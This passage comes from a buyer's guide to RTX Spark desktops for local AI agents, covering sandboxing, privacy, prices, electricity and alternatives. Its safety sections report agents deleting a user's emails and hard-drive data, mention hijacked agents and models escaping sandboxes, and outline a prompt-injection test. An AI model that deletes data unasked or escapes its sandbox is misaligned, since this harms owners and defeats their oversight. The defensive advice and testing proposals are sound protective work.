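| MXC process isolation | One program's access to files and the network | Developer or IT department | Microsoft describes no separate record | Released in October; only in agents that use it |
| MXC session isolation | The agent's account, desktop, clipboard and input | Developer or IT department | Actions under the agent's own account | In preview from June, for background work |
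| OpenShell | The agent's sandbox and its requests to cloud models | User | Nvidia's announcements mention no log | Not yet in Perplexity's Windows app |
| Defender | Signs of prompt injection and other attacks | Microsoft | Not specified for agents | Available to all Windows users |

NemoClaw automatically sets up a sandbox in WSL, so owners willing to use WSL don't have to wait for each Windows app to add one. If Hermes or OpenClaw is installed directly on Windows, it is worth checking what the installed version can access before leaving it running overnight.

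### What a sandbox can't prevent

MXC's rules cover files and network addresses, but many harmful actions use an address that the agent needs for its work. Yue's agent had to reach the mail service to sort the inbox. A rule that allowed the connection would also have let the agent delete emails, because the sandbox can't distinguish a sensible deletion from a mistaken one. For the same reason, the sandbox wouldn't stop a hijacked agent from emailing a private document through its owner's account.

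The mail service can set a finer limit. Many services let an app read messages without the right to delete or send them. If the owner grants the agent only read access, the service blocks deletions even if the model badly misunderstands its task. A separate payment card with a spending limit similarly restricts purchases.

Sandboxes can also have flaws. Microsoft acknowledged in June that language models are getting better at escaping them. Its plans include small virtual machines, which use the processor to help separate the agent from Windows and should be harder to escape.

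### Has anyone tested these safeguards?

No independent test of MXC or OpenShell on an RTX Spark machine appears to have come out by early December 2026. The closest is a study of MXC's code by Origin, which publishes security research. It covers ten ways MXC can confine a program, but Origin set out to document "how the isolation is built, not whether it holds".

The code was still a preview then, and Microsoft warned that nobody should treat any MXC configuration as a security boundary. Some of the rules MXC generated were "overly permissive", which Microsoft promised to address before general release. The October release suggests Microsoft now considers MXC ready for everyday use, but outside testers still need to check it.

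A useful test would hide harmless instructions in emails, documents and web pages, and count how often the agent followed them with the safeguards on and off. It would need many attempts, because even if an agent resisted all 100 of 100 independent attacks, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. The test should also run for several nights, so that the context fills up and the software has to shorten it.

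### Is a separate desktop safer?

Running the agent on a separate desktop protects whatever it can't reach from there. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026) includes a report of OpenClaw deleting data from a hard drive. If this happened on a desktop that held only copies, the owner could erase the machine, reinstall Windows and copy the files again. The owner's main PC would keep its documents, saved passwords and open banking sessions.

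Yue's accident shows the limit of this argument. The agent ran on a separate Mac mini, but it had access to the real inbox, so the emails were as exposed as they would have been on a laptop. The agent was also harder to stop because Yue was away from the machine.

Shared folders can cause the same problem. If the owner syncs a documents folder between the laptop and the desktop, the sync program will normally copy the agent's deletions to the laptop. It is safer to give the agent a read-only share and a second folder for its results. The desktop can also reach other devices on the home network, such as a storage drive with an old password. Putting the desktop on the router's guest network usually blocks that access, but also cuts the agent off from files its owner may want it to use.

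The desktop is therefore safer only if the owner also limits the agent's access to accounts, files and the network. A sensible setup gives the agent a Windows account without administrator rights and its own email address, to which the owner forwards selected messages. The owner should also know how to revoke the agent's access to each service from a phone, since a message to the agent may not stop it. These limits make the agent a little less useful. For example, it will miss an urgent email that nobody forwards.

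MXC's session isolation is meant to provide a similar separation on a single PC, without requiring the user to buy a second one. Microsoft also sells Windows 365 for Agents, in which the agent works on a disposable cloud PC. This keeps a hijacked agent away from the user's own computer but gives up local processing, the main privacy benefit of an RTX Spark desktop.

### How private is a local agent?

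The claim that data stays on the machine is true when a local model works on local files with no outside connections, but most useful agent jobs need at least one connection. NVIDIA's examples for Perplexity's agent differ a good deal in what leaves the PC. The table covers these examples and ASUS's example of a flight search, assuming the owner has turned off cloud models.

| Task | What leaves the desktop |
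|---|---|
| Finding avoidable fees in saved brokerage statements and tax returns | Nothing |
| Finding out why new users abandon an app | The main findings, which the agent posts to Slack |
| Correcting documents in a GitHub project | The corrected text |
| Watching for cheap flights | Destinations, dates and the home's internet address |

In the Slack example, the agent analyses the data on the PC but then sends the most interesting results to Slack's servers. The team may be happy with that, since it already uses Slack. Similarly, a local model can read an email without sending it to an AI company, but the mail provider already has a copy.

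Web searches can reveal private information even when the documents stay on the desktop. If an agent reads a medical letter and looks up the drug it mentions, the search engine receives the drug's name. With cloud models turned on, Nvidia's Switchyard may also send parts of the documents to the cloud. Disguising names and account numbers with OpenShell would help, but a description of an unusual illness in a small town can still identify someone.

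An exposed installation or a hijacked agent can leak the owner's files even if the model never uses the cloud. For the most sensitive documents, the safest choice is an agent with a local model and no internet access. It can still sort tax papers overnight, but it can't message its owner when it finishes.

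## What do they cost, and what are the alternatives?

An RTX Spark desktop costs about $5,000 with 64 GB of memory and roughly $6,000 to $7,600 with 128 GB. AMD machines with 128 GB start at $3,500. Savings on cloud fees alone seldom justify buying an RTX Spark desktop. It costs less than renting a similar open-weight model only if it works for much of the day, preferably on several requests at once.

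### Launch prices

| Desktop | Memory | Drive | Price | Market and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASUS ProArt GR1X | 64 GB | 1 or 2 TB | $4,999.99 | US, 18 November |
| MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ | 64 GB | 1 TB | €4,599 | Germany, 18 November |
| MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ | 128 GB | 4 TB | €7,999 | Germany, 18 November |
| Microsoft Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | 128 GB | 2 TB | $5,999.99 | US, 28 November |
| Dell Creator Edition Desktop | 128 GB | 2 TB | $7,590 | US, 28 November |

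The GR1X price comes from an Amazon listing described in Tech Stories Online's *ASUS ProArt GR1X (GR1X-BG0058AN, GR1X-VG0002AN, GR1X-BG0069AN) Mini PC Listed on Amazon US* (2026). ASUS named several US shops in its launch release but gave no prices. Timm reported the German prices, and Voltgrid News took the Dell and Microsoft prices from those companies' US stores. MSI's US price is less clear, but Voltgrid News includes the EdgeMesa in a comparison of machines under $6,000.

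German prices include 19% value-added tax (VAT), while US list prices leave out sales tax. Without VAT, the two EdgeMesa versions cost about 3,865 and 6,722 euros.

Microsoft's desktop is the cheapest 128 GB model in the table, but its cooling is designed for only 100 watts, according to Microsoft's *Introducing Surface RTX Spark Dev Box*. By the cube rule, a 140-watt chip would run about 12% faster at work that keeps it fully busy, but both chips should write text at nearly the same speed. The Surface has the USB-A port and headphone socket that the GR1X lacks. Microsoft's page offers it for pre-order, although Voltgrid News found it in stock on 28 November.

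RTX Spark laptops start at much lower prices than the desktops. Hunt listed models from $2,599 for Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra to $3,799 for Dell's XPS 16. Stout also gives a starting price of $2,599 for the ASUS ProArt laptops in *ASUS ProArt P16, P14 RTX Spark*. The GR1X costs nearly twice as much as the cheapest ProArt laptop, and Dell's desktop costs twice as much as the cheapest XPS 16.

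These ratios exaggerate the difference, because the starting price is usually for the smallest memory and sometimes for a lesser chip. The Lenovo Pro 9n laptop that Ackerman tried, for example, had 32 GB and the 18-core N1X. The fair comparison for a 64 GB GR1X is a 64 GB ProArt P16 with the full chip. The ProArt comes with an OLED screen, a keyboard and a battery, so at the same price it would be better value for anyone who doesn't need the desktop's extra power. Hunt and Bowden also concluded that a significantly higher price offsets the GR1X's extra performance.

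### How much of the price is due to the memory shortage?

AI data centers have been buying memory faster than manufacturers can make it, which has raised computer prices throughout 2026. The clearest example among small AI machines is the GMKtec EVO-X2, a mini PC with an AMD chip. The price of its 128 GB version rose from $1,999 to $3,499.99, according to a headline cited in Voltgrid News' *GMKtec EVO-X2 Power Draw* (2026). If memory accounts for the whole increase, each gigabyte became about $12 more expensive.

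That figure gives a rough idea of how much the shortage adds to the EdgeMesa's price. The 128 GB version costs 3,400 euros more than the 64 GB version, or 2,857 euros more before tax, but it also has 3 TB more storage. GMKtec charges $150 for an extra terabyte, and Dell charges around $400. At those rates, and treating a euro as worth a dollar, the extra storage accounts for 450 to 1,300 euros of the pre-tax difference, leaving roughly 1,600 to 2,400 euros for the extra 64 GB of memory.

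At $12 per gigabyte, the shortage would account for about $750 of that, or between a third and a half. The share is lower if a euro is worth more than a dollar. The rest covers what the memory would have cost without the shortage and whatever MSI adds for its top model.

Makers' pricing matters at least as much. Dell charges $1,590 more than Microsoft for a desktop with the same chip, memory capacity and drive size. Memory costs can't explain that gap, though Dell's case, cooling and support may explain some of it.

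Nvidia's Linux machines have become more expensive too. The DGX Spark cost $3,999 in StorageReview's *NVIDIA DGX Spark review*, and its price was the same in June 2026, according to Engadget's *Microsoft's Surface RTX Spark Dev Box will handle tougher AI workloads*. Dell once listed its own version, with the same GB10 chip, 128 GB of memory and a 4 TB drive, at $6,332.18. By 28 November, Dell had renamed that model and was charging $7,901 for it with a 2 TB drive.

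Some small AI machines have also been hard to buy. In June, Allan called stock levels of Apple's Mac Studio "terrible", though Apple has since updated the machine. ASUS's GB10 desktop, the Ascent GX10, was out of stock in the company's US store in late November.

Owners can't add memory later, so buyers who wait for prices to fall must either go without the machine or settle for 64 GB. A buyer who only wants to run a 27-billion-parameter model doesn't need the larger version and can avoid most of this cost.

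### What the electricity costs

A chip drawing a constant 140 watts would use 1,226 kilowatt-hours in a year, which would cost $221 at an assumed tariff of 18 US cents per kilowatt-hour. A realistic estimate would require the power draw of the whole machine, both under load and when idle.

The ASUS Ascent GX10 has almost the same chip as the RTX Spark desktops, so its power draw is a useful guide to theirs. ServeTheHome's *ASUS Ascent GX10 Review A New NVIDIA GB10 Solution* reports 42 to 47 watts at idle and 120 to 130 watts under load. The idle figure includes a fast network chip that draws power even with no cable attached. The RTX Spark desktops have a simpler 10-gigabit port and may draw less at idle. Under full load, the GR1X could draw more than the GX10 because its chip alone may use 140 watts.

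The table assumes 125 watts while the machine is working and 45 watts for the rest of the day.

| Hours of work per day | Electricity per year | Cost at 18 US cents | Cost at 35 euro cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 394 kWh | $71 | €138 |
| 2 | 453 kWh | $81 | €158 |
| 8 | 628 kWh | $113 | €220 |
| 24 | 1,095 kWh | $197 | €383 |

A machine whose agent works two hours a day uses 80% of its electricity while idle. Halving its idle power would save $33 a year, more than the owner could save by making the agent's work more efficient.

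Electricity is a small expense compared with the $5,000 purchase, but even when idle, this desktop would use more than $60 of electricity a year. One of the cheapest alternatives is to rent a server for an agent that uses a cloud model, which costs $5 a month, or $60 a year, plus the model's fees.

### When does a desktop cost less than the cloud?

ASUS promises "no per-token or per-generation fees" in the release carried by TechPowerUp, so the owner pays for tokens mostly up front in the purchase price, and then through the electricity bill.

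A cloud provider charges per million tokens, so the desktop's costs can be expressed in the same way:

cost per million tokens = (purchase price ÷ years of use + yearly electricity) ÷ millions of tokens written per year

The calculation below assumes a $5,000 GR1X, three years of use, no resale value and the electricity costs above. StorageReview measured 13.1 tokens per second with Qwen3.8-27B for one request, and 40 in total for eight at once. The last two columns show how long the desktop would take to pay for itself if a cloud provider charged $2 per million tokens for the same model or $25 for a frontier model. Both prices are assumptions, and a provider's current prices would give a better estimate.

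| Use per day | Tokens written per day | Desktop's cost per million | Payback against $2 | Payback against $25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours, one request at a time | 94,000 | $51 | Never | 6.4 years |
| 8 hours, one at a time | 377,000 | $13 | 31 years | 1.5 years |
| 24 hours, one at a time | 1.1 million | $4.50 | 8 years | 6 months |
| 2 hours, eight at once | 288,000 | $17 | 39 years | 2 years |
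| 8 hours, eight at once | 1.2 million | $4.20 | 7 years | 6 months |
| 24 hours, eight at once | 3.5 million | $1.50 | 2.1 years | 2 months |

Compared with using the same model in the cloud at $2, the desktop pays for itself within three years only if it handles eight requests at once, day and night. If it handles one request at a time for two hours a day, it never pays for itself, because its electricity alone costs $81 a year, while the cloud would cost $69.

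Handling eight requests at once triples the number of tokens generated for about the same power, so the electricity cost of a million tokens falls from 48 cents to 16 cents. A household with one agent will rarely have eight requests waiting, but a small office might, or an owner whose agent divides a large job among subagents.

The comparison also depends on how much the agent reads, because cloud providers charge for input too, usually at a lower rate than for output. If the agent reads 50 tokens for each one it writes, and the provider charges 30 cents per million tokens read, input adds $15 to the cloud cost of every million tokens written. For a desktop that reads 1,000 tokens per second and handles one request at a time for eight hours a day, counting input cuts the payback time from 31 years to about four.

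Much of an agent's input is history it has already sent, and many providers discount repeated text. If 90% of the input is repeated and costs a tenth of the normal price, the desktop takes nearly ten years to pay for itself, even though it can also reuse its earlier results. Local hardware therefore makes more financial sense for an agent that mostly reads new documents than for one that keeps adding to a long conversation.

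To process the designer's 140 PDFs on the example night, the model reads 280,000 tokens and writes 84,000. A cloud service would charge about 25 cents for that work at these prices. Keeping the desktop on all day and doing the work there uses about 22 cents of electricity, so the owner saves about 3 cents a night, not counting the desktop's $5,000 price.

#### Compared with a frontier model

Local processing looks much cheaper when compared with a frontier model. At $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, processing the same PDFs would cost $3.50 a night, or $1,278 a year. The desktop would pay for itself in a little over four years if it took over all of that work.

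But the smaller local model is likely to misfile more documents, and somebody has to find and correct the mistakes. If it made ten more mistakes a night and each took a minute to fix, the owner would spend about 61 hours a year on corrections. At $20 an hour, that time is worth $1,217, slightly more than the desktop saves.

A desktop also seldom replaces all of a person's cloud use. Microsoft promotes its Dev Box as a way to cut the cost of AI development, but says GitHub Copilot can shift "up to 20% of workloads" to local models. Someone who pays $100 a month for cloud models and saves the full 20% would need 25 years to recover the Dev Box's $6,000 price, not counting electricity.

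Some buyers need a new PC anyway. If the GR1X replaces a $1,000 desktop they would otherwise buy, avoided cloud fees have to cover only $4,000, and every payback time in the table falls by a fifth. The machine can also generate images and render video, which cloud services charge for separately. Walker claims only that local processing avoids cloud charges for the tasks it handles, which is true even when the buyer loses money overall.

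### How the alternatives compare

The table compares machines with unified memory. Prices are for 128 GB versions in the makers' US stores on 28 November.

| Platform | Cheapest 128 GB machine | Most memory | Memory bandwidth | AI software | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX Spark | $5,999.99, Microsoft, 2 TB | 128 GB | 300 GB/s | CUDA | Windows on Arm |
| Nvidia GB10 (DGX Spark and similar) | $5,999, ASUS, 1 TB, out of stock | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | CUDA | Linux |
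| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | $3,499.99, GMKtec, 1 TB | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | ROCm | Ordinary Windows or Linux |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 495 | $4,799, Beelink, 2 TB | 192 GB | – | ROCm | Ordinary Windows or Linux |
| Apple M5 Max | – | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | MLX and Metal | macOS |

The bandwidths for AMD's 395 and Apple's M5 Max come from Łysoń. ASCII.jp also gives 300 GB per second for the GR1X, in an article by さとまさ (2026), *1.1LのミニPCで120B級LLMをローカル実行 ASUS「ProArt GR1X」、最大128GBメモリー搭載*.

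#### AMD's Ryzen AI machines

Machines with AMD chips are the cheapest way to get 128 GB of memory. The GMKtec EVO-X2 with a 2 TB drive costs $3,649.99, which is $2,350 less than Microsoft's desktop with the same memory and storage. Microsoft's desktop has 17% more memory bandwidth, which speeds up writing text, and a faster Nvidia graphics processor, which speeds up reading prompts.

In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review*, the DGX Spark processed prompts much faster than a machine with AMD's Strix Halo, the chip family that includes the Ryzen AI Max+ 395. It was also generally faster at writing text, especially with long contexts. The difference was smallest with Gemma 3 27B, a dense model the same size as Qwen3.8-27B, because reading so many parameters for each token slowed both machines. The review is older than the RTX Spark desktops, so it gives only a rough idea of how they compare,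 and software updates may have changed the gap.

An agent that reads thousands of new tokens at every step would therefore benefit from Nvidia's chip, but one that wakes every half hour to check three emails would do almost as well on the cheaper machine.

AMD sells its own mini PC, the Ryzen AI Halo, which cost $3,999 in June, according to Engadget. Phoronix, a site that tests hardware on Linux, compared it with two other machines that use AMD's chips, the EVO-X2 and the Framework Desktop. Voltgrid News reports that the EVO-X2's chip averaged 80 watts in those tests, while the other two averaged 105 watts and were slightly faster. If all three ran constantly at those averages, the EVO-X2 would use 219 kilowatt-hours a year less than either of the others, saving $39 at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour.

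AMD's newer chips, code-named Gorgon Halo, also allow more memory than any RTX Spark desktop. Amir reported in October that machines with 192 GB were available. DeepSeek V4 Flash takes 160 GB at 4.5 bits per parameter, so it could fit on one if the owner can assign enough memory to the graphics processor.

#### Apple's Mac mini and Mac Studio

Apple's advantage is memory bandwidth. The M5 Max can read a model's parameters at 614 GB per second, about twice as fast as the GR1X. A 15 GB model could produce at most 41 tokens per second on the M5 Max and 20 on the GR1X, a difference that would help an agent that reasons at length before each step.

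Łysoń's figure is for the M5 Max in the MacBook Pro. Apple usually gives the Mac Studio its larger chips and the Mac mini smaller ones with less bandwidth, so comparing the two desktops requires the bandwidth of the exact chip in each. Alderson wrote in late August that Apple had just updated both desktops, and gave an Amazon price of $2,499 without specifying the model or amount of memory.

Tom's Hardware recommended a Mac Studio as the natural comparison for people who want only fast text generation and a lot of memory. The model it considered had 546 GB per second of memory bandwidth, twice the DGX Spark's. But Macs don't run CUDA, and an agent that has to operate Windows programs would need a different computer.

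#### Nvidia's DGX Spark and similar machines

The DGX Spark is the closest alternative because it shares the RTX Spark's design. Dell sells a desktop of each kind with 128 GB of memory and a 2 TB drive, and charges $311 more for the DGX type, which runs Linux. The DGX type also has a 200-gigabit network connection for joining several machines, so the premium is modest for a developer who plans to add a second one, but wasted on someone who wants one computer and prefers Windows.

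Availability is a bigger problem. In October, Clark (2026) described the DGX Spark as scarce in *Nvidia's DGX Spark has a match from Dell, minus the markup* and noted that Dell's version cost $1,000 less. By late November, the only 128 GB GB10 desktop Voltgrid News found in stock at the makers' stores it visited was Dell's, at $7,901.

#### A PC with a graphics card

An ordinary graphics card can also be a better buy if the model fits in its memory. Corsair's $3,999.99 FlexPrime V20C, which has an Intel Arc Pro B70 card, produced 19.8 tokens per second in StorageReview's test of Qwen3.8-27B. It was 51% faster than the GR1X and costs $1,000 less. The card's memory bandwidth is 608 GB per second, about twice that of the GR1X.

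With eight requests at once, the GR1X was 13% faster than the Corsair, and the EdgeMesa almost matched it with 39.8 tokens per second. Small differences between the results may not mean much, because the Corsair ran Linux while the RTX Spark desktops ran Windows, and StorageReview didn't give the prompt length for every machine. A 120-billion-parameter model wouldn't fit on the Corsair's card, so the unified-memory machines are the practical choice for larger models.

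### What CUDA adds

CUDA is most valuable to people who write or modify AI software. Łysoń considers the GR1X a more natural choice than an Apple or AMD machine for developers who use CUDA, PyTorch (a popular toolkit for building models) or Nvidia's TensorRT. Much research code is also released for Nvidia hardware first. Owners of AMD or Apple machines may have to wait for a compatible version, change the code or find a substitute.

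Walker's examples include fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on new material. A company might fine-tune a model on its past support emails so an agent answers in the same style. Walker says owners can do this with a program called Unsloth. CUDA also lets a developer test code on the desktop before running it on Nvidia chips in a data center.

Someone who only wants to run a finished model needs CUDA much less. StorageReview ran the same program, llama.cpp, on Nvidia's chips through CUDA and on Intel's card through an alternative called SYCL. An agent sends requests to the model server the same way in both cases, so it doesn't depend on which graphics processor the server uses.

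Microsoft's desktop costs $2,350 more than the EVO-X2. A developer who earns $400 a day would recover that difference if CUDA saved six days of making software work on AMD's chip. Someone who installs Hermes once and never edits the code is unlikely to save that much time.

### What Windows on Arm adds and costs

Windows lets an agent work in the programs that many people already use. An agent on a GR1X can, for example, operate Photoshop, which has no Linux version. さとまさ reports that ASUS Japan has begun selling the GR1X to businesses and presents Windows 11 as a way to keep existing programs and working methods.

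Developers can still use Linux tools through WSL. Ackerman, a longtime consumer technology reviewer, prefers the familiar Windows desktop but acknowledges that many AI developers would rather have Linux.

The drawback is limited compatibility. Windows can translate most programs written for Intel and AMD chips, but not drivers, the software it uses to control hardware. An old scanner or audio interface may not work if its maker never wrote an Arm driver. Some VPN programs and the anti-cheat systems in online games can have the same problem because they install their own drivers.

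Arm support in creative software is improving. Walker says InDesign now has an Arm version, as Illustrator does, Photoshop's Camera Raw no longer needs translation, and Substance 3D Painter has a native version in public beta. A buyer who depends on a beta should test it with real projects before retiring an older PC.

AMD's machines avoid the issue because they run ordinary Windows, so they are the safer choice for an agent that has to use an old accounting program or a device with an unusual driver. For an agent that works mainly with files, web pages and a model server, the type of processor matters little. Windows matters little too, because Hermes and OpenClaw also run on Linux.

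In *MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ review*, Kampman (2026) says the decision depends on how much a buyer is willing to give up for Windows. A buyer who chooses Windows at Dell loses the fast network connection but saves $311. AMD's machines also run Windows, so the choice between them and RTX Spark depends on how much a buyer will pay for CUDA and faster prompt processing.

### What reviewers recommend

Reviewers mostly like the performance and object to the price. Tom's Guide summed up its week with an RTX Spark mini PC as "Power user heaven, wallet hell". Bithrey, among the more favourable reviewers, called the GR1X attractive and its creative and local AI performance impressive, but criticised its cost and ports.

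Ackerman, who also writes for a shop that sells these PCs, finds 128 GB of memory for the graphics processor compelling for people who already run local models, but considers it an open question whether agents will become the main reason to buy one.

Łysoń is more sceptical, describing the GR1X as one of several increasingly interesting machines for local AI rather than a revolution. Łysoń says Nvidia was somewhat late to a market where AMD and Apple already had products. The version Łysoń tested has 64 GB of memory and can't run the 120-billion-parameter models in Nvidia's advertising, so the doubts about who needs the GR1X apply most directly to that version.

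Going by the reviewers' reasons, these machines suit a fairly narrow group of buyers: developers who need both CUDA and Windows, creative professionals who would use the graphics processor every day, and offices with enough confidential work to keep a local model busy. For a private agent that mostly sorts mail and files, a 64 GB laptop or a PC the owner already has is a cheaper place to start. It costs only cents to try the same open-weight model in the cloud on a few non-confidential documents and see whether it is good enough before spending $5,000 on a machine to run it.
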